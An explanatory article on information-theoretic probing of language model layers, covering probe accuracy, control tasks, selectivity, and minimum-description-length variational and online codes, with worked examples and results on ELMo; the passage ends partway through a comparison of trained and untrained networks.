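# Information-Theoretic Probing: Measuring What Transformer Layers Encode About Language

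## What is a probe, and why is its accuracy hard to interpret?

Information-theoretic probing measures, in bits, how much the internal vectors of a language model reveal about a property of language, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The name covers two proposals from 2020. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much the vectors help compress the labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, estimated the mutual information between vectors and labels. Both proposals responded to a problem with an older, simpler method that is still widely used. In that method, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe (or, by some researchers, a diagnostic classifier), to predict the property from the vectors, then report how often it is right. The problem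 is that this accuracy is hard to interpret, even though the probe is easy to train.

### What a Transformer layer outputs

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. Every layer receives one vector per token and outputs one vector per token, of the same length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step for layer ℓ in two lines, leaving out a rescaling operation:

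h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to the incoming vector, so the output of layer ℓ is the starting vector plus everything the layers up to ℓ added.

Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love" in "love is blind" and "greed can blind love". BERT, a Transformer from Google (2019) whose attention runs in both directions, starts with the same vector for "love" in both sentences, apart from a marker of position. A few layers later, the two vectors differ more because attention has mixed in information from different neighbouring words. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer a representation.

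Several of the experiments below use ELMo (2018), a model older than BERT. It has two layers of LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time, instead of a Transformer. Probing works the same way on ELMo because it also outputs a vector for every token at every layer.

### What a probe does

The labels come from text that linguists have annotated. A part of speech is a word class. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, has 45 part-of-speech tags, including separate ones for singular and plural nouns. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses 16 coarser tags from the Universal Dependencies project. A dependency relation is the grammatical tie between a word and the word it depends on. For example, "love" is the subject of "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love". A semantic role is the part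 a phrase plays in an event. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) gives the example of the verb "eat" and the phrase "strawberry ice cream", which takes the label A1, roughly the thing eaten. The paper's probe receives only the vectors for the verb and the phrase, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes it with two functions. The original model f turns a text x into an output, computing vectors f_ℓ(x) at each layer ℓ along the way. The probe g maps those vectors to a property z. A researcher runs f, with its weights frozen, over annotated text and stores the vectors from one layer. The researcher then trains g on one part of the text and scores it on another. The usual split of the Penn Treebank gives about 950,000 labelled vectors to train on.

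The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the vector, A is a matrix with one row per tag, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. An MLP probe adds one or two hidden layers between the vector and the scores, often with hundreds of units each, and can fit patterns that no linear function can.

Suppose the probe scores 87.8%. Belinkov asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. He notes that researchers have read good scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these words.

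### Measuring information in bits

Information theory has exact definitions, which we can illustrate with a simple made-up corpus. Half of its tokens are nouns and half are verbs. The model represents each token with one of two vectors, a or b, which are equally common. Nouns make up 90% of the tokens with vector a, and verbs make up 90% of those with vector b. We call the label T and the vector R.

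Entropy is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The entropy of the labels is 1 bit if tokens are split evenly between nouns and verbs. If 99 tokens in 100 were nouns, it would be only 0.08 bits, because the label would be almost certain in advance. For 45 equally common tags, it would be 5.49 bits.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after looking at the vector:

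H(T|R) = −Σ p(r, t) log₂ p(t|r)

In the toy corpus either vector leaves −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits. The difference between the two quantities is the mutual information, the amount by which the vector reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

With two kinds of vector one can simply count. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and hardly ever repeat, so nobody knows the true probability p(t|r) that a given vector belongs to a noun. The probe supplies an estimate of it, q(t|r). Cross-entropy is the average penalty for using that estimate on labels that follow the true distribution:

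H_q(T|R) = −Σ p(r, t) log₂ q(t|r)

Its value equals H(T|R) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones. That divergence is never negative. It follows, as Pimentel and colleagues spell out, that H(T) − H_q(T|R) can't exceed the mutual information, and that a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. (On a finite test set one only has an estimate of the bound, which sharpens as the set grows.)

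Accuracy depends only on a probe's top guess, so probes with the same accuracy can have very different cross-entropies. On the toy corpus, one probe gives the more common tag for each vector a probability of 0.9, which matches the tag's actual frequency, and has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits. Another gives that tag only 0.7. Its top guesses are the same, so its accuracy is still 90%, but its cross-entropy is 0.637 bits and the bound on mutual information drops from 0.531 to 0.363. An overconfident probe that gives the more common tag 0.999 is also right 90% of the time. On the other 10% of tokens, it gives the true label a probability of only 0.001, for a loss of almost ten bits per token, which brings its average cross-entropy to 0.998 bits. Judged by that probe, the vectors would appear to contain almost no information about parts of speech.

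The last tool is the data-processing inequality. For any function c,

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R))

The function might round the vector, delete half its coordinates or replace it with the identity of the word. None of these can add information about the label. If we split the toy vectors into four equally common kinds, of which 100%, 80%, 20% and 0% are nouns, the mutual information is 0.639 bits. If c then merges the first two kinds back into a and the last two back into b, the mutual information falls to 0.531 bits. The best accuracy any probe could reach is 90% both before and after the merger, so in this example accuracy doesn't reflect the difference between the two representations, even with a perfect probe.

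Researchers usually train probes by minimising cross-entropy, so they could report it without extra work. But this would not show how much of a good score, in whatever unit, they should credit to the representation and how much to the probe, a question that came to worry them in 2018 and 2019.

### Untrained networks score well

Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared training objectives in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs of similar design on language modelling, translation, autoencoding (reproducing the input) and skip-thought (predicting the neighbouring sentences), and probed each with an MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The probing tasks were part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging, which uses 1,327 much finer labels that largely fix how each word combines with its neighbours. As a baseline, they also probed an untrained LSTM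 with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1.

With all the annotated data, the probe on this random network came within about 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman then cut the probe's training data to a tenth and to a hundredth. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the better of the two LSTM layers in each case. The trained model is the bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, and the last column is a look-up table that gives each word its most frequent tag.

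| Task and share of probe data | Untrained network | Trained language model | Look-up table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| CCG supertags, 100% | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| CCG supertags, 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| CCG supertags, 1% | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

Zhang and Bowman attribute this result to memorisation. An untrained network's vectors still depend on the surrounding words, so different surroundings give different vectors. A probe with enough examples can therefore recover which words are nearby and memorise which tag goes with each combination. To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word some steps away from the current one, out of roughly a thousand words of middling frequency. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained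 one. Training seems to replace some of the detail about word identity with information more useful for tagging, which a probe can learn to use from few examples. Tagging accuracy barely reflected this improvement when the probe had plenty of data.

Transformers have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to emotional photographs in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar experiment, in which a simple probe on the layers of a BERT with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than one would expect from an untrained network. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes this effect. The harder cases are effects that look large compared with chance but are typical of a random network. The proposed remedy is to also run the whole analysis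 on randomised copies of the same architecture. For probing, this test eliminates some findings and shrinks others.

### Control tasks and selectivity

While a random network is a control on the representation, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control on the probe. They kept the trained model and its vectors but replaced the linguistic task with one that has no linguistic content.

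The control task for part of speech assigns each word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word gets that tag, so if "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labelled an adverb in every sentence. Knowing English grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize the arbitrary tag. It can do this only for words in its training data, so its score can't exceed the share of test tokens that are such words, plus correct guesses on the rest. For dependency edges, the real task is to find the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

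Selectivity is the accuracy on the linguistic task minus the accuracy on its control task. Hewitt and Liang measured both on the first layer of ELMo, for part of speech (per cent; selectivity in points):

| Probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
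| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The real-task accuracies are nearly identical. But the large MLP predicts arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so it can presumably memorize real labels too. Zhang and Bowman's look-up table shows that remembering one tag per word is enough for about 90% accuracy. This probe's 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors represent parts of speech as such. On dependency edges, the same kind of probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

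Differences in memorisation can also distort comparisons between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, and earlier papers had read gaps of this kind as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer, which is closer to the input, makes words easier to identify, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. They also ran an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors. An MLP probe reached 97.1% on this network and 97.0% on ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the trained layer. Without the selectivity scores, a reader might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

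Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* builds them for part-of-speech and dependency probes, following Hewitt and Liang. Belinkov points out that assigning a random label to each word type suits properties of words, but the equivalent for other properties is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one solution, tested on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether a vector taken from the model's written-out reasoning will lead to a right answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all vectors from the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors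 from the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control by 0.284 and 0.263 on average for the two models, measured by AUROC, a ranking score where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. A control task rules out only the form of memorisation it imitates, so researchers have to guess the shortcut beforehand.

### Smaller probes and less data

Before 2020, researchers had two ways to make probe accuracy distinguish a trained representation from a random one, or a real task from a control task. Zhang and Bowman gave the probe less training data, while Hewitt and Liang mainly made the probe smaller. Both methods rely on the intuition that a general rule takes fewer examples and fewer parameters to learn than a long list of special cases.

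Restraining a probe works to some extent. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and 12 points on random ones. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, but on dependency edges it badly hurt accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped at the right strength. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it mostly did not help. It lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity on part of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. Hewitt and Liang found good settings for most of the methods they tried, but only within narrow ranges, and they picked the final ones by hand.

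The weak point of probe accuracy is that it depends on choices the experimenter makes. In Zhang and Bowman's table, a probe for parts of speech does better on a trained language model than on an untrained network by 3, 5.5 or 20 points, depending on how much data the probe gets. The experiment gives no reason to prefer one of these figures, and a researcher who wants a large gap can get one by choosing a small training set. The size of the probe raises the same problem. One MLP design on one layer of ELMo has a selectivity of 4.5 or 16.6, depending on the size the experimenter chooses.

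Selectivity does not settle the choice of probe either, because the most selective probe may not be the most accurate. On dependency edges with moderate dropout, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe (the simplest kind for pairs of words) had an accuracy of 90.4% and a selectivity of 16.7, while a two-layer MLP had 94.7% and 1.3. The MLP may be memorising, but it may also be finding syntactic information in the vectors that no bilinear function can extract, and Hewitt and Liang think that some of its extra accuracy comes from this. There is no rule for how much accuracy to give up for a point of selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues would always choose the more accurate probe, and they say that the choice between a representation that encodes a structure and a probe that has learned the task is a false one. Barez and colleagues, six years later, still advise the least expressive probe unless extra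 complexity is "justified", but someone must then decide what counts as a justification. Voita and Titov thought both remedies relied on the same manual tuning, and they proposed including the probe's complexity in the score itself, measured in bits.

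## How does compressing labels measure what a layer encodes?

Voita and Titov measure a representation by the fewest bits Alice would need to send a set of labels to Bob. Both already have the representations x₁, …, xₙ from one layer, for example one vector for every word in the Penn Treebank, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, she can send much less, because Bob can work out most of the information himself, but if the vectors have nothing to do with the labels, she has to send every label in full. Voita and Titov only calculate the length of the message and don't build it.

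Alice's message has to cover the labels and, in some form, the probe she uses to shorten them. Adding the two lengths together is an idea from the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*). A complicated explanation is worth using only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to state.

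### The cost of the labels

Without using the vectors, Alice can encode each label in log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. This is the uniform code, and it takes n log₂ K bits for n labels. The Penn Treebank has 950,028 training words and 45 tags, so its uniform code is about 5.2 million bits long.

She can do better by giving short codewords to likely labels. Take four tags with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. But each codeword rules out others. Once Alice has used 0, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all possible bit strings, and 10 rules out another quarter. In general, a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the possible strings, and these fractions can't add up to more than 1. This rule, the Kraft inequality, means that codeword lengths correspond to probabilities.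 A label with probability p should get −log₂ p bits, so the four codewords suit tags with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Most probabilities don't give whole numbers of bits. Alice gets around this by encoding the whole sequence of labels together, in which case rounding costs at most one bit in total. Suppose that she and Bob already share a trained probe p(y|x). The codelength is then

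L_p = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

which is exactly the cross-entropy loss that researchers minimise when they train a probe, summed over the dataset. In the toy corpus of nouns and verbs, the probe that matches the true frequencies lets Alice send the more common tag for 0.15 bits and the rarer one for 3.32 bits, or 0.469 bits on average. So anyone who trains a probe in the usual way is already shortening Alice's message.

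### Why Alice has to pay for the probe

Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and he can't train it because he has no labels. If Alice could send it without adding to the length of the message, her best strategy would be to use a probe that memorises the labels. A large enough probe can learn to give every label in the dataset a probability close to 1, even if the labels are random, so the message would shrink to almost nothing.

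That would be cheating, because nobody can compress random labels. There are Kⁿ possible sequences of labels and far fewer short messages, so most sequences can't be given a short message. Blier and Ollivier (2018) show in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that, for labels drawn uniformly at random, any code has at most a 2^(−δ) chance of saving more than δ + 1 bits. The chance of saving more than 11 bits is therefore less than one in a thousand. The bits missing from Alice's message must be in the weights of the probe. They checked this on MNIST, which has 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using a code that includes the weights. With the true labels, the total length fell well below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, the total settled at the length of the uniform code and the weights contained no information.

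The same logic applies to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A probe that predicts 93% of arbitrary tags must have memorized the tags of thousands of words, and Alice would have to send that word-to-tag mapping.

The obvious way to pay is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights θ first and the labels second:

L_two-part = L_param(θ) + L_p_θ

The obvious way doesn't compress the labels if she sends the weights as a computer stores them. The default probe in Voita and Titov's experiments has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, or about 2.07 million weights. At 32 bits each, they take up 66 million bits, nearly 13 times as many as sending the labels without a probe. Most of those bits are wasted, because changing the twentieth binary digit of a weight hardly affects the predictions. Voita and Titov use two codes that avoid this waste, both of which Blier and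 Ollivier had already compared on image classifiers.

### The variational code

The variational code still sends weights, but only as precisely as the labels require. To derive it, suppose Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability density that says which weights are likely before anyone has seen a label. If Alice rounds each of the m weights to a precision ε, the prior gives the rounded weights a probability of about α(θ)εᵐ. By the rule for codewords, they cost

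−log₂(α(θ)εᵐ)

Halving ε adds one bit per weight. We still need a way to choose the precision, which should be high for weights that matter and low for the rest.

So Alice replaces each weight with a distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width. We call the distribution over all the weights β. A wide curve means that any value in a broad range would work about as well. A "bits-back" argument gives how many bits it takes to send β.

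Alice has to send some particular set of weights, so she draws one from β. She needs random bits for the draw, and she can use the bits of some other message that she owes Bob anyway. Picking θ from β to precision ε uses up −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) of those bits. She then sends θ at the price set by the prior, followed by the labels. After decoding, Bob has everything that Alice had. He can run the same training procedure, arrive at the same β, and work out which bits she must have used to pick θ. He has now received part of the other message for free, so Alice can subtract those bits from the bill:

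−log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) + log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) = log₂(β(θ)/α(θ))

The precision ε has dropped out. Averaging the right-hand side over β gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and the prior, and adding the average cost of the labels gives the full codelength:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_(θ∼β) Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Alice needs 6.6 bits to send a weight precisely, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is good enough, she needs 1.2 bits for a weight with the same mean. A weight whose distribution matches the prior takes no bits, since Alice has told Bob nothing about it.

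Alice chooses β to make the total as small as possible, so she narrows a weight's distribution only when that saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the divergence. L_var is the negative of the evidence lower bound, the standard objective of variational inference, so existing software can minimise it. The researcher stores a mean and a width for every weight, draws fresh weights at each training step, and minimises the average cross-entropy per label plus KL(β‖α)/n. The divergence is divided by n because Alice sends the weights once for the whole dataset, not once per batch. After training, the codelength is the full divergence plus the summed cross-entropy, both in bits.

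The choice of prior also determines what kind of probe training produces. Voita and Titov use Bayesian compression (Louizos et al., 2017), whose prior favours weights near zero and ties together the weights attached to the same neuron. If a neuron saves fewer bits on the labels than its weights take to encode, training pushes the whole neuron towards zero and the researcher can delete it. In the probe for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer, this pruning left 664 of the 1,024 inputs, 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second. By our arithmetic, about 40,000 of the original 2.07 million weights remain.

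The variational codelength L_var is an upper bound on the Bayesian codelength. The Bayesian code averages the predictions of every possible set of weights, each counted according to the prior, which requires too much computation for a neural network. L_var exceeds the Bayesian codelength by an amount that depends on how far β is from the exact posterior, the distribution over weights that the prior and the labels together imply. A long variational code can therefore mean either that the labels are hard to predict from the vectors or that bell curves describe the right weights poorly. The codelength also depends on the choice of prior, which *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls "seemingly arbitrary" and addresses by proposing variational codes that adapt the prior. Blier and Ollivier were less worried about this choice because they had tried Gaussian priors of various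 widths and got similar results.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, doesn't require sending any weights, because Bob can also train a probe once he has some labels.

Alice and Bob agree in advance on the form of the probe, the random seed, the training procedure and a series of points t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Bob now has t₁ labelled vectors, so both of them train a probe on these and, with the same seed, get identical weights θ₁. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels from t₁ + 1 to t₂, and Bob decodes them with his copy. They then train a new probe on all t₂ labels, use it for the next block, and continue until Bob has everything. The codelength is

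L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1.

A changing series of probes gives a proper code for the whole dataset because of the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item times that of the second given the first, and so on. Any procedure that predicts each item from earlier ones therefore defines a single distribution over whole sequences, and its codelength is the sum of the prediction losses. Grünwald and Roos point out that this closely resembles cross-validation, except that the test data always come after the training data.

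Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the dataset and double the endpoint each time until it reaches 3.2%. The remaining blocks end at 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has about 950 labels and the last has about 475,000. Alice encodes the last block with a probe trained on the other half of the data. The schedule requires ten training runs, and their training sets add up to almost exactly 100% of the data. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, the whole procedure takes about as much compute as training one ordinary probe.

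To compute the online codelength of one layer:

1. Run the frozen model over the annotated text and store the layer's vectors with their labels. Shuffle them once, and keep the same order for every layer in the comparison.
2. Start the total at t₁ log₂ K bits.
3. For each i from 1 to S − 1, reset the probe to its initial weights and train it on examples 1 to tᵢ. Then freeze it and sum its cross-entropy over examples tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.
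4. Convert each sum to bits and add it to the total. Most software uses natural logarithms, so this means dividing by ln 2, or 0.693. If the software reports an average loss, multiply by the number of labels in the block first.
5. Divide n log₂ K by the total to get the compression.

Bob must be able to repeat every training run exactly, so Blier and Ollivier require an explicit rule for when to stop. Voita and Titov stop their standard probes when the loss on a separate development set no longer improves. Strictly, Bob then also needs the development labels, which the codelength doesn't include. The omission is the same for every layer, so it should affect the absolute number of bits more than comparisons between layers.

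Early blocks can also take more bits to send than they would with the uniform code, because a large network trained on very few examples can give high probability to wrong labels. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the number of bits per label fell below the uniform code's after 1,000 images, but the running total didn't until 5,000. Letting Alice and Bob switch between several models, or between versions of one model with different amounts of training, reduces the problem.

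The blocks can also be as small as a single label. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, use this version and divide the total by the number of labels to report bits per example. Their probe predicts whether a language model took its answer from the prompt or from memory. Its input is only the top five importance scores that an explanation method gives to words in the prompt, so retraining it takes little compute. Retraining after every label would be infeasible for vectors with a thousand coordinates and a million labels.

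### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that we have 1,000 labels from four equally common classes. The uniform code takes 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in total. We compare two layers, A and B, using blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 labels.

| Labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, bits in block | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, bits in block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
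| 1–100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 0.6 | 120 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| All | | 600 | | 800 |

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the codelength achieved, so it is 2,000/600 = 3.3 for layer A and 2,000/800 = 2.5 for layer B. A standard experiment that trained on the first 400 labels and tested on the other 600 would give the same loss for both layers. The 200-bit difference in codelength comes entirely from the second and third blocks, where only the probe on layer A had already learned most of the pattern.

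If we plot the number of bits per label against the number of labels sent, each block is a rectangle, and the total codelength is the area under the resulting staircase. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes the online code this way. Voita and Titov say more loosely that the code is "related to" the area under the learning curve, because learning curves for probes usually show accuracy.

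Zhang and Bowman's results depended on the amount of training data. The online code adds up results from several amounts, so nobody has to pick one, but the schedule still determines how much each amount counts. In the example, the last block has 60% of the labels, so it strongly influences the total. The schedule also affects the total length. If Alice and Bob trained only once, after 100 labels, and the code length per label then stayed at 1.0 and 1.8 bits, the totals would be 1,100 and 1,820 bits and the compression would drop to 1.8 and 1.1. Figures for two layers are comparable only if the labels, the schedule and the training procedure are the same.

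Blier and Ollivier's "compression ratio" is the inverse of this fraction, so lower is better in their tables. The baseline is the uniform code, which ignores how common each label is, so compression can be high even if the probe ignores the vectors. If 99 tokens in 100 are nouns and the rest are verbs, a probe that always predicts these frequencies needs 0.08 bits per label instead of 1, a compression of about 12. Only the saving beyond this comes from the vectors, and the mutual information between vectors and labels limits it.

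### What the probe costs under each code

The variational code has a separate term, KL(β‖α), for the bits needed to describe the probe. The online code has no such term, but Voita and Titov get one by subtraction. They train a final probe on the full dataset and compute its cross-entropy on the same labels, which is how many bits the labels would take if Bob already had the trained probe. Subtracting this from the online codelength gives the extra bits needed because he doesn't have it.

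In the worked example, suppose the final probe uses 0.25 bits per label on either layer, or 250 bits for the dataset. Describing the probe then takes 600 − 250 = 350 bits for layer A and 800 − 250 = 550 bits for layer B. On the plot of bits per label, this estimate is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at the final loss, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it.

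It is less clear whether those bits describe the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the split heuristic because every bit Alice sends encodes a label and none encodes a weight. Bob ends up with the weights, so the message must contain that information, but no separate part of it encodes them. They prove that the difference, known as the regret, is on average at least as large as a suitably defined description length of the trained weights. The proof covers networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. A probe that still needs 0.25 bits per label does not fit that closely, so for many probes, figures like the 350 and 550 bits are better read as a measure of how slowly the probe learned than of its size.

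Measured this way, a probe is expensive under the variational code if it needs many precise weights, and under the online code if it needs many examples. Voita and Titov argue that both costs reflect one property, the strength of the regularity that links vectors to labels. They also see them as principled versions of the two older remedies, smaller probes and less data. There is some theory behind this. For simple statistical models that satisfy a list of strong assumptions, Blier and Ollivier note that two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach the same length,

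n H(Y|X) + (d/2) log₂ n

where H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy of the labels and d is the number of parameters. Each parameter then costs half of log₂ n, or about 10 bits for a dataset the size of the Penn Treebank. However, neural networks usually violate all of these assumptions. A rule can also be short to state and still hard to find by training, such as whether an even number of a vector's coordinates are positive. So the agreement between the two codes has to be checked by experiment. It failed on CIFAR-10, where Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89,000 bits and their best online code 45,300, but Voita and Titov found similar codelengths from both on ELMo and suspect that the earlier gap came from the particular variational method.

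Voita and Titov consider the online code easier to implement than the variational code. It works with any existing probe and its usual training settings, and the researcher trains the probe on larger and larger subsets of the data. For the variational code, the researcher has to replace the probe's layers with Bayesian ones, change the loss and choose a prior. Training is also slow, and Voita and Titov ran it for at least 200 passes over the data to give the pruning time to work. The advantage is that they could inspect the pruned probe to see how large a network the task needed.

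## When does codelength tell us more than accuracy?

Voita and Titov tested their two codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns each word type a random tag, and on networks with random weights. Accuracy had been a poor measure in both settings. Both experiments used ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, so the results do not describe a Transformer.

### Real tags and random tags

The first experiment used the 950,028 training words of the Penn Treebank and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting that had shown low selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's tests. Layer 0 contains the word vectors beneath ELMo's two LSTM layers, and each word's vector there is the same in every sentence. Each table cell gives the result for real part-of-speech tags first, then for random tags. Codelengths are in kbits, taken here as 1,024 bits because only that reading fits the paper's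 compression figures.

| Layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but encoding the random tags takes far more bits. Voita and Titov comment that "MDL is correct, accuracy is not". That criticism of accuracy seems too strong, because even a perfect probe would predict random tags better at this layer. A random tag depends only on the word, which a layer-0 vector identifies, while a real tag also depends on the sentence. Codelength also reflects how hard it is to learn the mapping from vectors to tags. The mapping is easier to learn for real tags because words with similar vectors often share a tag.

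The variational code also prunes the probes, and those for random tags end up larger. On layer 1, the probe for random tags kept 824 inputs and hidden layers of 272 and 260 units, or about 307,000 weights, against 40,000 for real tags. The ratio is also around seven on layers 0 and 2. But a small probe isn't by itself a sign of a good representation. The smallest of the six probes, with about 17,000 weights, was for real tags on layer 0, where the codelength was nearly twice that of layer 1. Nothing in a layer-0 vector distinguishes the noun "love" from the verb, so Alice has to send bits to correct the probe's predictions, however simple the probe is.

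Codelength has its clearest advantage over accuracy in the comparison between layers 1 and 2. Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With one seed, layer 1 was more accurate (97.48% versus 97.31%), and with another, layer 2 was (97.48% versus 97.38%). These gaps amount to about 96 and 57 of the 56,684 words in the test set. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength than layer 2 with all five seeds.

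Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for real tags with only the two narrowest probes, and higher for random tags with the other eight. Codelength was shorter for real tags in all ten settings and on every layer, and they conclude that MDL probes don't need a search for settings.

The numbers for real tags support this, since the online codelength on layer 1 ranged only from 87 to 96 kbits. For random tags on the same layer, it ranged from 477 to 790 kbits. Random tags therefore took more bits than real ones with every probe, but they could take 5.4 or 8.8 times as many, depending on the probe. All ten probes were MLPs trained with the same optimiser and starting learning rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether codelength would be as stable for a linear probe or a different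 training procedure.

### Trained and untrained networks

In the second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. They kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison tests only what training added to the two LSTM layers. They used seven "edge probing" tasks, in which a probe labels one or two stretches of text from their vectors alone. Three of the fourteen comparisons are below, with the trained network first and the untrained one second. A constituent is a phrase such as a noun phrase, and the coreference task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

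| Task and layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code, kbits | Online code, kbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Constituents, layer 1 | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2 / 90.4 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

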